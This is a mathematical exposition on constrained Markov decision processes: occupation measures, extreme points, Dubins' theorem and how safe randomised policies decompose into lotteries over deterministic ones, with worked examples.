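The lottery needs only a few policies if only a few expected totals have to match. Suppose these totals are expected reward and expected cost, and both vary continuously over a compact safe set. Plotting them for every safe policy gives a compact convex region in the plane. The safe policies that map to a given corner of this region form a closed face of the safe set, and by Krein–Milman that face contains an extreme point, so every corner comes from an extreme safe policy. By Carathéodory's theorem, a lottery over at most three of these extreme policies can then match any safe policy's reward and cost. With d totals, d + 1 policies are enough.

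Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove the same bound for the set of all policies in a large class of models without assuming continuity. In one argument, they restrict the agent to finitely many actions in each state. This makes the set of occupation measures compact, so they can apply Krein–Milman.

### Sets that are not compact

The representation can fail when a constraint is a strict inequality. Suppose the expected cost in the one-decision example must be strictly below 0.3. The permitted probabilities are then those with 0 ≤ p < 0.3. This set is convex, but its only extreme point is 0, because every other permitted p lies between 0 and a slightly larger permitted number. The only mixture of extreme points is therefore "never" (p = 0), so a safe policy such as p = 0.2 has no representation. There is also no best safe policy, since the expected reward can get arbitrarily close to 0.3 without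 reaching it. Requiring the expected cost to be at most 0.3 fixes both problems.

A set can also fail to be compact because it is unbounded. If we drop the discounting from the machine example and consider only operators with a finite expected number of runs, that number can be any value from 0 up. The only extreme point of the set of occupation measures is then "shut down at once", so the occupation measure of an operator who runs the machine exactly once is not a mixture of extreme points. Capping the expected number of runs at 10 makes the set compact again and adds a second extreme point at 10.

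Compactness is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose we require the operator to shut the machine down eventually with probability 1. The set of trajectory distributions that satisfy this is not closed, because "run n times, then shut down" approaches "run forever" as n grows. But every policy that meets the requirement is still a lottery over the policies "run n times, then shut down", each of which also meets it.

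### Which processes have compact sets

The safe set is a polytope, and therefore compact, when there are finitely many states and actions, the discount factor is below 1 and the budget has the form "at most B". If there is a continuum of states or actions, compactness depends on how the process behaves in the limit.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2024) work with two alternative sets of conditions in *A note on weak compactness of occupation measures*. Both require a compact action set in each state and some technical regularity.

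- The weak conditions require the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state to vary continuously with the current state and action. The set of available actions may not suddenly shrink in the limit: if actions are available in a series of states and both converge, the limiting action must be available in the limiting state.
- The strong conditions require the probability of landing in any given set of states to vary continuously with the action. They require no continuity in the current state.

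Despite the names, neither set of conditions implies the other. For example, a robot that moves exactly as far as it chooses can satisfy the weak conditions but not the strong ones. Its probability of landing on a given spot jumps from 0 to 1 when it chooses the distance to that spot. Under either set of conditions, the trajectory distributions form a compact metric space, so Choquet's theorem applies to them directly.

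A limit of occupation measures that meet the safety constraint must also meet it. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, assume non-negative costs that are lower semicontinuous, which means that a cost may drop suddenly in the limit but may not jump up. A cost of 1 for driving faster than 30 is lower semicontinuous, but a cost of 1 for driving at 30 or faster is not, because speeds just below 30 have cost 0 and 30 itself has cost 1. With such costs, a compact action set and weakly continuous transitions, they show that the occupation measures within all the cost bounds form a compact set. If any policy meets the bounds, then some policy that meets them minimises the remaining cost. They include infinite occupation measures in the set so that a process that runs forever can be a limit.

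To keep the occupation measures finite, we also need to control how long the process lasts. A process is absorbing if it ends after a finite expected time under every policy, but Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau point out that this is not enough to make the set of occupation measures compact. Suppose the agent first picks a positive whole number n or infinity. If it picks a finite n, it enters a corridor that takes n steps to walk through with probability 1/n, and otherwise the process ends. If it picks infinity, the process ends at once. The expected time in the corridor is 1 step for every finite n and 0 for infinity. As n grows, that one expected step spreads more thinly over a longer corridor, and the occupation measures do not converge.

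The process has to be uniformly absorbing, which means the expected time remaining after step n must shrink to 0 at a rate that holds for all policies. Under the strong conditions, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau showed that the set of occupation measures is compact if and only if the process is uniformly absorbing. Under the weak conditions, uniform absorption also gives compactness if the end state is isolated from the others. Discounted processes always qualify, since we can treat the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends after each step. The expected time remaining after n steps is then γⁿ/(1 − γ) for every policy, which is less than 0.0003 when γ = 0.9 and n = 100.

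A budget on expected time in the corridor causes no problem, because the sudden drop from 1 to 0 keeps the limit policy within the budget. But suppose the agent has to inspect the corridor and so must spend at least one step there in expectation. The policy for every finite n meets this requirement but the limit policy does not, so the set of policies that meet it is not closed.

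## Without a constraint, the extreme points are the deterministic policies

Choquet's theorem expresses a policy as a lottery over extreme points but does not identify those points. In a finite discounted process with no safety constraint, the extreme points are exactly the occupation measures of the stationary deterministic policies. The proof uses the conservation law from the first section, whose equations are often called the flow equations, and also gives the weights in the lottery.

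### A policy fixes its occupation measure

Let v(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s, which is the sum of m(s, a) over the actions. An agent with a stationary policy π takes action a in s with probability π(a | s), so m(s, a) = v(s) π(a | s). The flow equations then become

v(s) = ρ(s) + γ Σ v(s′) π(a′ | s′) P(s | s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs (s′, a′). There is one equation and one unknown for each state.

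These equations have only one solution. Suppose there were two, and let d(s) be the difference between them in state s. The starting terms ρ(s) cancel, so d equals γ times what we get by moving d one step forward through the process. Moving d only redistributes the amounts among the states, which cannot increase the sum of their absolute values. That sum is at most γ times itself, and γ is less than 1, so the sum must be 0.

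So a vector is the occupation measure of π if it satisfies the flow equations and its entries in every state have the proportions that π prescribes. We can therefore recover a policy from m by dividing m(s, a) by v(s). Wu and colleagues show that any other stationary policy that produces m differs from this one only in states where v(s) = 0.

### Both directions of the proof

Take a stationary deterministic policy φ, and suppose its occupation measure m is a weighted average of two others, m₁ and m₂, with positive weights. If φ does not take action a in state s, then m(s, a) = 0, so m₁(s, a) and m₂(s, a) must also be 0 because neither can be negative. The flow equations have only one solution that is 0 for every action φ does not take, so m₁ = m₂ = m, and m is an extreme point.

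The policies must be stationary, because a deterministic policy with memory can have an occupation measure that is not an extreme point of the polytope. In the red and green example, the deterministic policy "only after red" takes the costly action with probability 0.3 in the deciding state, so its occupation measure lies strictly between those of "never" and "always".

For the other direction, suppose a stationary policy π randomises in a state y that it visits. For each action a that π may take in y, let πₐ be the policy that always takes a in y and agrees with π everywhere else, and let vₐ(y) be the expected discounted number of visits to y under πₐ. This number is positive, because the agent's choice in y cannot affect whether it reaches y the first time.

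We want to write m as a mixture of the occupation measures of the policies πₐ, with weights w(a). Only πₐ takes action a in y, so the mixture takes it w(a) vₐ(y) times in expectation. These numbers must be proportional to π(a | y), which means that

w(a) = C π(a | y) / vₐ(y),

where the constant C makes the weights add up to 1. With these weights, the mixture has the right proportions in y. It also has them in every other state, because there all the components act like π. And it satisfies the flow equations, because they are linear. The mixture is therefore the occupation measure of π. Its components differ from one another, since they take different actions in y, so m is not an extreme point.

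Denardo and colleagues call this splitting the policy at y and state that no other weights work. The constant C is v(y), the number of visits under π itself.

Wu and colleagues give a shorter proof of the second direction. For every corner of a polytope, some linear function is larger at that corner than anywhere else. Here the linear function is the expected total of some reward, and every finite process has a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal for that reward, so the corner must belong to that policy. The proof relies on the existence of such an optimal policy, and it does not give the weights.

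If the agent can start in any state, different stationary deterministic policies have different occupation measures. With 10 states and 4 actions, the polytope then has 4¹⁰ corners, or about a million, but a lottery over at most 31 of them can reproduce any policy's occupation measure.

### Why the weights differ from the coin's probabilities

Consider a process with a single state s and γ = 1/2. Action a stays in s, and action b ends the episode. An agent tosses a fair coin at every step. It is still in s after t choices with probability 1/2ᵗ, and the discount multiplies that visit by another 1/2ᵗ, so the expected discounted number of visits is

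1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3.

Each action accounts for half of this, or 2/3.

The policy "always a" takes a for a discounted total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 and never takes b. The policy "always b" takes b once. To get 2/3 for action a, the lottery must select "always a" with probability 1/3. It then selects "always b" with probability 2/3, which gives 2/3 for action b as well.

| Agent | Action a | Action b |
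|---|---|---|
| Fair coin at every step | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| "Always a" | 2 | 0 |
| "Always b" | 0 | 1 |
| Lottery with weights 1/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Lottery with weights 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The lottery has to give "always b" the higher probability because an agent that draws "always a" takes a at every step, while an agent that draws "always b" acts only once. The even lottery has the same occupation measure as an agent that takes a with probability 2/3 at each step.

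If an agent takes a with probability p at each step, the weight on "always a" for a general discount factor γ is p(1 − γ)/(1 − γp). If γ = 0.9 and the operator runs the machine with probability 1/2, the weight on "always run" is only 1/11. As γ approaches 1, the weight shrinks towards 0 while the total under "always a" grows without limit. When p = 1/2, the product of the weight and this total approaches 1, which is the expected number of times the agent stays. At γ = 1, no weight makes the mixture match the agent.

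A similar correction applies when the objective is a long-run average instead of a discounted total. The occupation measure is then the fraction of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) assumes that every stationary policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states, and proves that the extreme points are again the stationary deterministic policies. If a policy randomises in one state, the weight of each deterministic policy in the mixture is proportional to the probability of its action times the average time the agent takes to return to that state under that deterministic policy.

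Luo and Pappas apply this to a sensor that must decide when to transmit its readings. In a simplified version where every transmission succeeds, suppose one policy transmits every second step and another every third step. They differ only in what the sensor does two steps after its last transmission. If it tosses a fair coin at that point, half of its cycles last two steps and half last three. It therefore spends 2/5 of its time in the short cycles and 3/5 in the long ones, and these fractions are the weights on the two policies. The average transmission rate is 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.4.

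### Splitting in every state

We can split a policy that randomises in many states at one state after another, but the number of components multiplies. With ten states and two actions in each, this can produce 1,024 policies. Eugene Feinberg and Uriel Rothblum's *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012) gives a method that needs at most 11, each differing from the one before in exactly one state.

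Denardo and colleagues set out the algorithm for finite discounted processes. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Choose any stationary deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomised policy uses.
2. Give it the largest weight for which its weighted occupation measure does not exceed m in any entry.
3. Subtract this weighted measure from m. At least one action that the agent was randomising over is now used up in some state.
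4. In that state, switch to an action that still has something left, and repeat with the remainder.

The remainder has no negative entries. If we divide it by the weight still to be assigned, it satisfies the flow equations, so it is again an occupation measure and we can repeat the procedure. This is the previous section's proof of Carathéodory's theorem, applied to policies. Each subtraction moves the current point directly away from a corner until it reaches a smaller face.

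In each state, every action the agent uses beyond the first is surplus. If the agent uses three actions in a state, two of them are surplus. Each round removes at least one surplus action, so the number of policies is at most one more than the total number of surplus actions.

A process from Denardo and colleagues illustrates the algorithm. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with probability 1/2 each and stays there forever, and γ = 1/2. Each state therefore has 1/2 × 2 = 1 expected discounted visit whatever the agent does, so the entries of m are the action probabilities. Suppose the agent takes b with probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, and otherwise takes a. If we start with "always a", its weight can be at most 0.5, the probability of a in state 2. We then switch state 2 to b. This second policy can have weight at most 0.3, because 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 is left for a in state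 1. The last policy, "always b", gets the remaining 0.2.

| Weight | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | a | a |
| 0.3 | a | b |
| 0.2 | b | b |

If we start instead with the policy that takes b in state 1 and a in state 2, that policy gets weight 0.2, "always a" gets 0.3, and the policy that takes a in state 1 and b in state 2 gets 0.5. Suppose every use of b costs 1. The first lottery has a component with an expected cost of 2, while no component of the second costs more than 1. So the choice of starting policy can determine whether all the components stay within a budget, even though it doesn't change the occupation measure.

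Sometimes an action is used up in two states at once. If the agent in this example takes b with probability 1/2 in both states and we start with "always a", the next policy with positive weight is "always b", which differs in both states. Denardo and colleagues insert an intermediate policy with weight 0 so that each policy still differs from the previous one in only one state, and they use this case to show that zero weights are sometimes unavoidable.

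### Neighbouring corners

If the agent can start in any state, an edge of the polytope joins two corners exactly when their policies differ in one state. With 10 states and 4 actions per state, each corner has 30 neighbours, one for each alternative action in each state.

This helps find the best trade-offs between several expected totals, such as reward and cost. These trade-offs form the Pareto front, where no policy can improve one total without worsening another. Luo and Pappas show that the front consists of flat pieces whose corners come from deterministic policies, so one can explore it by moving from a policy to its neighbours. A point on the front lies on the boundary of the achievable totals, so with K totals, a mixture of K deterministic policies is enough to reach it, rather than K + 1.

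But an edge between achievable totals does not always come from a single edge of the polytope. Suppose action b earns 1 and costs 1 in each state of the two-state example. The four deterministic policies then have reward and cost (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 2). These points lie on a line segment whose ends belong to "always a" and "always b", which differ in both states. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that in discounted processes, for almost all rewards and transition probabilities, the two ends of every edge on the boundary belong to policies that differ in just one state.

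### Processes that may never end

The theorem on extreme points extends beyond finite processes. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) covers undiscounted processes that may have a continuum of states and actions. Each process has a costless end state, which some policies may never reach. The paper proves that a finite occupation measure is extreme among the finite ones if and only if it comes from a stationary deterministic policy. The proof does not assume compactness or continuity. Earlier versions for general state spaces assumed discounting or a finite expected duration under every policy.

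Without those assumptions, the extreme points are not enough to represent every policy. Piunovskiy and Zhang give an example that we can describe with two rooms. The agent starts in each room with probability 1/2. In room 1, it can stay or move to room 2. In room 2, it can stay or try to leave, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. Every step in a room costs 1, and the budget is 3.

Only one stationary deterministic policy has a finite expected cost. It moves on from room 1 at once and always tries to leave room 2. This takes 3 steps on average from room 1 and 2 from room 2, so the expected cost is 2.5. An agent that tosses a fair coin in room 1 spends an average of 2 steps there, which raises the expected cost to 3, still within the budget. But no mixture of stationary deterministic policies has an expected cost of 3, because the expected cost of every mixture is either 2.5 or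 infinite.

In this example, a deterministic agent with memory can have the same occupation measure as the agent with the coin by staying in room 1 once and then moving on.

Piunovskiy and Zhang also prove that, under some conditions, a problem with J budgets has an optimal policy that is a mixture of J + 1 stationary deterministic policies. Besides the conditions on costs, actions and transitions from the previous section, they assume that some policy meets the budgets at a finite cost, and that any policy with an infinite occupation measure incurs an infinite total of at least one cost. The two-room example is consistent with this result because the only goal is to meet the budget, so the deterministic policy with cost 2.5 is as good as the agent with the coin. The theorem does not guarantee that every optimal policy is such a mixture.

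### Which policies a lottery can contain

In their paper on absorbing processes, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau describe the smallest face that contains a given occupation measure m. An occupation measure n belongs to this face exactly when, for some constant c, n is at most c times m everywhere. We can then subtract n/c from m without getting negative entries, so n can have weight 1/c in a mixture equal to m. The face therefore contains exactly the occupation measures that can have positive weight in some mixture equal to m.

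In the example with γ = 1/2, the discounted total for action a is 2 under "always a" and 2/3 under the coin, so c = 3 and the weight is at most 1/3. In a finite process, a suitable c exists whenever n uses only state-action pairs that m also uses. The dimension of the face is then the number of surplus actions.

A continuum of states makes the condition stricter. Suppose the agent sees a number x drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, takes b with probability x and a otherwise, and the process ends. The policy "always b" is 1/x times as likely as this agent to take b, and that ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0. So no lottery for this agent gives "always b" a positive probability. The rule "take b if x is at least 0.2" can have a weight of up to 0.2, because it is at most five times as likely as the agent to take b in any state.

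No finite lottery over deterministic rules has this agent's occupation measure. A lottery over n rules can give b at most 2ⁿ different probabilities as x varies, but the agent gives it infinitely many. An infinite lottery can match the agent by drawing a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking b whenever x is at least the threshold.

If only some expected totals have to match, a finite lottery is enough. The agent takes b with overall probability 1/2, and so does an even lottery over "always a" and "always b". For uniformly absorbing processes, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that a lottery over at most d + 1 stationary deterministic policies can match d expected totals. Their proof picks an extreme point of the set of occupation measures with the required totals. Because the totals impose only d linear conditions, this point is a mixture of at most d + 1 extreme points of the full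 set of occupation measures, and those come from deterministic policies. They believe the result is new even for a single total, where two policies suffice.

They also give a formula for the smallest number of policies needed. Each occupation measure with the required totals has a smallest face containing it, and the formula adds 1 to the lowest dimension among these faces. This many policies always suffice, but the formula can exceed the true minimum because its proof relies on the false converse mentioned in the previous section. For example, if the two totals are the expected uses of b after red and after green, they determine the occupation measure completely. At the centre of the red and green square, the formula then gives three policies, but a lottery over two opposite corners is enough. The formula is exact whenever it gives 1 or 2.

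### The same totals with different histories

Even in a finite process, a mixture of stationary deterministic policies may have the same occupation measure as a randomised policy but a different trajectory distribution. Denardo and colleagues cite an example by Feinberg with only two stationary deterministic policies, where no stationary policy that genuinely randomises has the same trajectory distribution as a mixture of the two.

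In the process with γ = 1/2, the agent that tosses a fair coin is still in s after ten choices with probability 1/1,024. Under the lottery with weights 1/3 and 2/3, the probability is 1/3, because an agent that draws "always a" never leaves s.

The match also depends on the discount factor. With the same lottery and coin but γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes a is 10/3 under the lottery and only about 0.91 under the coin. Without discounting, the expected number is infinite under the lottery and 1 under the coin. If action a is harmful, a safety test based on discounted totals with γ = 1/2 cannot distinguish an agent that usually stops within a few steps from one that has a one-in-three chance of never stopping.

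## What a budget constraint does to the extreme points

Without a safety constraint, the corners of the polytope of occupation measures come from stationary deterministic policies. A budget removes the corners that exceed it. The others remain corners, because removing points from a set cannot turn a corner into an average of other points. But the budget also creates new corners, such as p = 0.3 in the one-decision example. A stationary policy that produces one of these must randomise, though Dubins' theorem limits how much.

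### Dubins' theorem

Lester Dubins published the theorem in *On extreme points of convex sets* (1962). Suppose that the intersection of a convex set P with every straight line is closed and bounded, and that we impose K linear constraints on P, each of which fixes or bounds the value of a linear function. Then every extreme point of the remaining set is a weighted average of at most K + 1 extreme points of P, even if P has infinitely many dimensions.

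*A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022) illustrates this with a plane that meets a cube in a triangle. Each corner of the triangle lies on an edge of the cube, so it is a weighted average of two of the cube's corners. Adding a second plane that crosses the triangle leaves only a segment. Each end of the segment lies on a side of the triangle, and therefore on a face of the cube, so it is a weighted average of at most three of the cube's corners.

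Henrion, Kružík and Weis (2026) give a short proof in *Extreme points and faces in the moment problem*. Let S be the part of P that satisfies the constraints, let x be an extreme point of S, and let F be the smallest face of P that contains x. As before, F consists of the points that can have positive weight in a mixture equal to x. So for any y in F, we can start at x and move a little way directly away from y without leaving F.

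Suppose F contained two different points y and y′ at which all K linear functions had the same values. We could then construct two more points:

1. Move from x directly away from y to a point z in F. Then move from z towards y′ until the displacement from x is parallel to the line from y to y′. Call this point x′.
2. Move from x a little way directly away from x′. Call this point x″.

Both x′ and x″ agree with x in all K values, so they satisfy the constraints. But x lies strictly between them, which is impossible for an extreme point of S.

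Different points of F therefore have different lists of K values, so F has at most K dimensions. Since F is finite-dimensional and every line meets it in a closed and bounded piece, F is compact. By Carathéodory's theorem, x is an average of at most K + 1 extreme points of F, and these are also extreme points of P.

The condition on lines is necessary. For example, the segment from 0 to 1 without its ends has no extreme points. Requiring the value to be exactly 1/2 leaves a single point, which is an extreme point of the constrained set but not an average of extreme points of the segment.

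The proof also shows that, with one constraint, the two components must have different values of the linear function. With two constraints, if a point needs three components, their pairs of values do not lie on a line. Henrion and colleagues credit this observation to Weizsäcker and Winkler.

Victor Klee extended the theorem in 1963 to points that are not extreme. If the smallest face of S that contains a point has dimension k, then the point is a mixture of at most K + k + 1 extreme points of P. Under a single budget, for example, a policy on an edge of the safe set is a mixture of at most three deterministic policies.

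### From K budgets to K + 1 policies

Each of the K budgets is a linear constraint on the occupation measure, so every extreme point of the safe set is a mixture of at most K + 1 stationary deterministic policies. At least one of the best safe policies is an extreme point and therefore has this form.

The same argument limits an agent that randomises at every step. In a finite process, the dimension of F is the number of surplus actions, which are the actions the agent uses in each state beyond the first. An extreme point therefore has at most K surplus actions. With one budget, the agent randomises in at most one of the states it visits, and only between two actions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proves that discounted processes with countably many states have an optimal policy with at most K surplus actions, if some policy meets all the budgets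 and certain compactness and continuity conditions hold.

Such an agent may still have to randomise repeatedly, because it can return to the same state. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore describe another kind of optimal policy, which is stationary and deterministic from some step onward. Before that step, randomising adds at most K actions in total to those a deterministic policy would use. For example, in the process with γ = 1/2 from the previous section, action a stays in the only state and action b ends the episode. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has an expected discounted total of 2/3 for each action. Another agent takes a with probability 2/3 at the first step and always takes b after that. Its total for a is 2/3, and its total for b is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The two agents have the same occupation measure, but the second randomises only at the first step.

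Denardo and colleagues add that we can order the policies in an optimal mixture so that each differs from the next in exactly one state. With one budget, the mixture then consists of two policies that differ in only one state.

In a 2025 paper, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau extend the bound to absorbing processes with very general state and action spaces. They prove that every line meets the set of occupation measures in a closed and bounded piece. Dubins' theorem therefore applies even when the set is not compact, as in the earlier example where the agent picks the length of a corridor. They state the result for constraints that fix the expected totals. The version for budgets follows because an extreme point of the safe set is also extreme in the smaller set of policies with exactly the same expected costs.

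Fewer than K + 1 policies may be enough. If a policy stays strictly below a budget, a small enough change to the policy cannot break that budget, so we can leave it out of the count. We can also leave out a budget if the other budgeted quantities determine the one it limits. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (Sun and Pappas, 2026) studies a scheduler that allows at most one of K sensors to transmit at a time. Each sensor has a limit on how often it may transmit, and another limit applies to all transmissions together. These K + 1 budgets suggest K + 2 policies, but the total frequency is the sum of the K individual frequencies, so K + 1 policies are enough.

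Each component in this example is a deterministic policy together with one of the recurring sets of states in which that policy can settle. The set matters because Sun and Pappas minimise a long-run average cost. A deterministic scheduler may stop updating a data source forever, and the scheduler's long-run behaviour then depends on where it starts.

### At least one component breaks the budget

The bound of K + 1 does not require the components to be safe. If an extreme point of the safe set is not deterministic, at least one of the stationary deterministic policies in its mixture must be unsafe. Otherwise the extreme point would be an average of other points of the safe set, which contradicts the definition of an extreme point.

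With one budget B, the new corner has a cost of exactly B. Its two components have different costs, so one cost must be below B and the other above it.

In the process with γ = 1/2, suppose that each use of a costs 1 and the budget is 2/3. The agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has a total cost of exactly 2/3, so it is safe. The possible occupation measures, written as (total for a, total for b), form the segment from (0, 1) to (2, 0). The budget keeps only the part from (0, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). The coin-tossing agent's occupation measure is the endpoint (2/3, 2/3), so it is an extreme point of the safe set. The lottery we found earlier for this agent selects "always a" with probability 1/3, but that policy is unsafe because it costs 2, three times the budget.

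Allowing deterministic policies to use memory doesn't help here. The agent stays in the same state until it takes b, so a deterministic policy can only use a some fixed number of times and then take b, or use a forever. Using a k times costs

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2(1 − 2⁻ᵏ).

| Uses of a before b | Expected discounted cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 |
| a forever | 2 |

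Only the policy with k = 0 is within the budget of 2/3, so no mixture of safe deterministic policies ever uses a. The coin is therefore not such a mixture, and neither is any other safe policy that uses a with positive probability.

A mixture of policies that use memory can have a smaller overrun. A lottery that selects "use a once, then b" with probability 2/3 and "always b" with probability 1/3 has the same occupation measure as the coin, but its worst component has cost 1 instead of 2.

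Memory can also remove the problem entirely for particular budgets. If the budget were 1, the new corner would be (1, 1/2), the occupation measure of "use a once, then b". Every safe occupation measure would then be a mixture of that policy and "always b", both of which are safe. A stationary policy could reach that corner only by randomising, taking a with probability 2/3 at each step.

### When every component fails

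With one budget, at least one component of a safe mixture is always safe, because the costs cannot all be above their average. This guarantee does not extend to two requirements, since every component may violate at least one of them. An example is Main and Randour's commuter, who wants to be on time with probability above 90% and to have an expected journey time below 27.

The relevant deterministic policies are to take the bicycle at once, to keep trying the train, or to try the train some number of times and then take the bicycle, which requires memory to count the attempts. Every other deterministic policy arrives on time less often than "always train", which itself misses the target.

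A mixture of "always train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" meets both requirements, although whichever policy the commuter draws fails one of them. "Always train" isn't punctual enough, so the other policy must be punctual enough for the mixture to reach 90%. Since no deterministic policy meets both requirements, the other policy's expected journey time must be at least 27 time units, and "always train" must be fast enough to bring the average below 27.

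The probability of arriving on time depends on the whole journey. Main and Randour's general theorem covers such requirements, because it applies to any d payoffs that depend on the complete history, as long as each has a finite expectation under every policy. For any policy, some mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic policies, which may need memory, has the same expected payoffs. They conclude that in many problems randomisation is useful only for balancing the payoffs against one another. If some expectations are infinite but well defined, mixtures of at most d + 1 deterministic policies can approximate the expected payoffs but may not match them.

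### An exact test for one budget

For a finite discounted process with one budget B, we can determine exactly when the cut creates randomised corners. All extreme points of the safe set are deterministic if and only if no edge of the original polytope joins a corner that costs strictly less than B to a corner that costs strictly more. ("Deterministic" here means that the occupation measure belongs to a stationary deterministic policy.)

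To prove this, suppose first that such an edge exists. The cost changes linearly along it, so exactly one point x on the edge costs B. If x is an average of two safe points, both lie on the edge, because an edge is a face. Neither costs more than B, and their average cost is B, so both cost exactly B and therefore equal x. So x is an extreme point of the safe set. But it lies strictly inside an edge, so it is not a corner of the original polytope.

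Now suppose an extreme point x of the safe set is not a corner of the original polytope. By the proof of Dubins' theorem, the smallest face containing x has at most one dimension. Since x is not a corner, this face is an edge with x strictly inside it, and the ends of the edge have different costs. If the cost of x were below B, we could move a little way in both directions along the edge and stay within the budget, so x would not be extreme. The cost of x is therefore exactly B, with one end of the edge below B and the other above it.

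Every safe occupation measure is a mixture of safe stationary deterministic policies exactly when no edge crosses the budget. This is because the safe set is the convex hull of its corners, and an edge that crosses the budget creates a new corner that is not such a mixture. For a single budget, this test therefore settles the third opening question, provided that the deterministic policies are stationary and the mixture only has to match the occupation measure.

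The test should check only the edges, because a diagonal can cross the budget without creating a new corner. In the earlier process, the agent sees red or green with equal probability and then chooses a or b once, where b costs 1. The four deterministic policies form a square and cost 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. With a budget of 1/2, the diagonal from "always a" to "always b" crosses the budget at the centre, but every edge has one end that costs exactly 1/2, so the process passes the test. The centre is an average of two corners with different costs, as Dubins' theorem requires of a new corner, but it isn't extreme. Henrion and colleagues use the diagonals of a quadrilateral in the same way to show that the converse of the theorem fails.

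With a budget of 0.3, the process fails the test. Both edges from "always a" lead to policies with cost 1/2, and each edge crosses the budget limit at one of the two randomised corners we found earlier.

### Changing one action at a time

We can also test for an edge without drawing the polytope. If the agent can start in any state, an edge joins two stationary deterministic policies exactly when they differ in one state. The condition on starting states matters because a policy may specify actions for states it never reaches. Suppose the agent always starts in the same state. One policy stays there forever, while another moves to a second state and takes action b there. The first policy might prescribe action a in the second state, so the two policies differ in two states. An edge still joins them, because the first policy never reaches the second state.

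In general, an edge joins two corners when their policies choose different actions in exactly one state that both visit. A mixture of the two then has exactly one surplus action, so the smallest face containing it is one-dimensional. If only one policy visits a state, we can change the other's unused action there to match, and if neither visits it, we can give both the same action. So every edge joins some pair of policies that differ in a single state. Conversely, changing a policy's action in one state moves it along an edge if the agent reaches that state, and otherwise changes nothing.

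An equivalent test therefore does not depend on which states the agent can reach. The safe set has only deterministic corners if and only if changing a stationary deterministic policy's action in one state never moves its expected cost from strictly below B to strictly above B. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are about 16 million pairs of policies that differ in exactly one state, and the test must check them all.

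Most budgets B between the lowest and highest policy costs create a randomised extreme point. A stationary deterministic policy that costs less than B can be changed into one that costs more, one state at a time. If no stationary deterministic policy costs exactly B, one of these changes must jump from below B to above it, and the budget constraint then creates a randomised extreme point. A finite process has only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so at most finitely many budgets in this range can avoid creating one.

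Having one deterministic policy that costs exactly B doesn't always make every corner of the safe set deterministic. Suppose red has probability 0.3 and green has probability 0.7, the agent sees the colour before it chooses, and the budget B is 0.3. "Take b only after red" costs exactly 0.3. But switching from a to b after green raises the cost of "always a" from 0 to 0.7, which exceeds the budget. The safe set therefore has a randomised corner, where the agent never takes b after red and takes it with probability 3/7 after green.

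A process can pass when all the changes in expected cost have the same size. With ten equally likely colours, changing the action after one colour changes the expected cost by 0.1. A budget of 0.3 passes, and the safe deterministic policies are those that take b after at most three colours. A budget of 0.35 fails, because changing the action after a fourth colour takes the cost from 0.3 to 0.4.

Several budgets can together create a new corner even when each passes the test on its own. This happens in the earlier square with equally likely colours if there are two budgets of 1/2. Under the first, b costs 1 after either colour. Under the second, b costs 1 after red and a costs 1 after green. Each budget cuts the square along a diagonal, so each passes the test on its own. Together they leave a triangle whose corners are "always a", "b only after green" and the centre of the square, where the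 agent tosses a fair coin after either colour. The centre is a new corner, although it is not on any edge of the square. With K budgets, we have to examine faces of up to K dimensions.

### The value lost without randomisation

Someone who insists on safe deterministic policies may have to accept a lower reward. Suppose the best safe policy under one budget is a mixture of φ, which is within the budget, and ψ, which exceeds it, and that the lottery selects ψ with probability q. The expected reward is then (1 − q)V(φ) + qV(ψ), where V stands for the expected reward of each policy. Switching to φ loses

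q(V(ψ) − V(φ)).

We can choose φ and ψ to differ in a single state, so the loss is small if no single choice makes much difference. For example, if each use of b earns 1 in the process with ten colours and a budget of 0.35, the best randomised policy earns 0.35 and the best safe deterministic policy earns 0.3. The loss is larger in the process with γ = 1/2 and a budget of 2/3. If each use of a earns 1 there, the coin earns 2/3 and the only safe deterministic policy earns 0.

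Switching to φ may be far from the best deterministic choice. Suppose an agent is offered three jobs in turn and can accept or decline each one. There is no discounting, and the total expected cost must not exceed 10.

| Job | Cost | Reward | Reward per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 2.6 |

The best randomised policy spends the budget on the jobs with the highest reward per unit of cost. It always accepts job 1, which leaves 4 units, and accepts job 2 with probability 4/5. Its expected reward is 18 + 4/5 × 14 = 29.2. As a lottery, this policy accepts only job 1 with probability 0.2, at a cost of 6, and accepts jobs 1 and 2 with probability 0.8, at a cost of 11. The second component is unsafe because its cost exceeds the budget.

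If we keep only the safe component, the agent earns 18 from job 1. The best safe deterministic policy accepts jobs 2 and 3, which together cost exactly 10 and earn 27. It declines job 1, the only job that the best randomised policy always accepts. So removing the randomness from the best randomised policy doesn't always give the best deterministic one. The expected reward of a lottery over safe deterministic policies is an average of their rewards, so it can't exceed 27 either.

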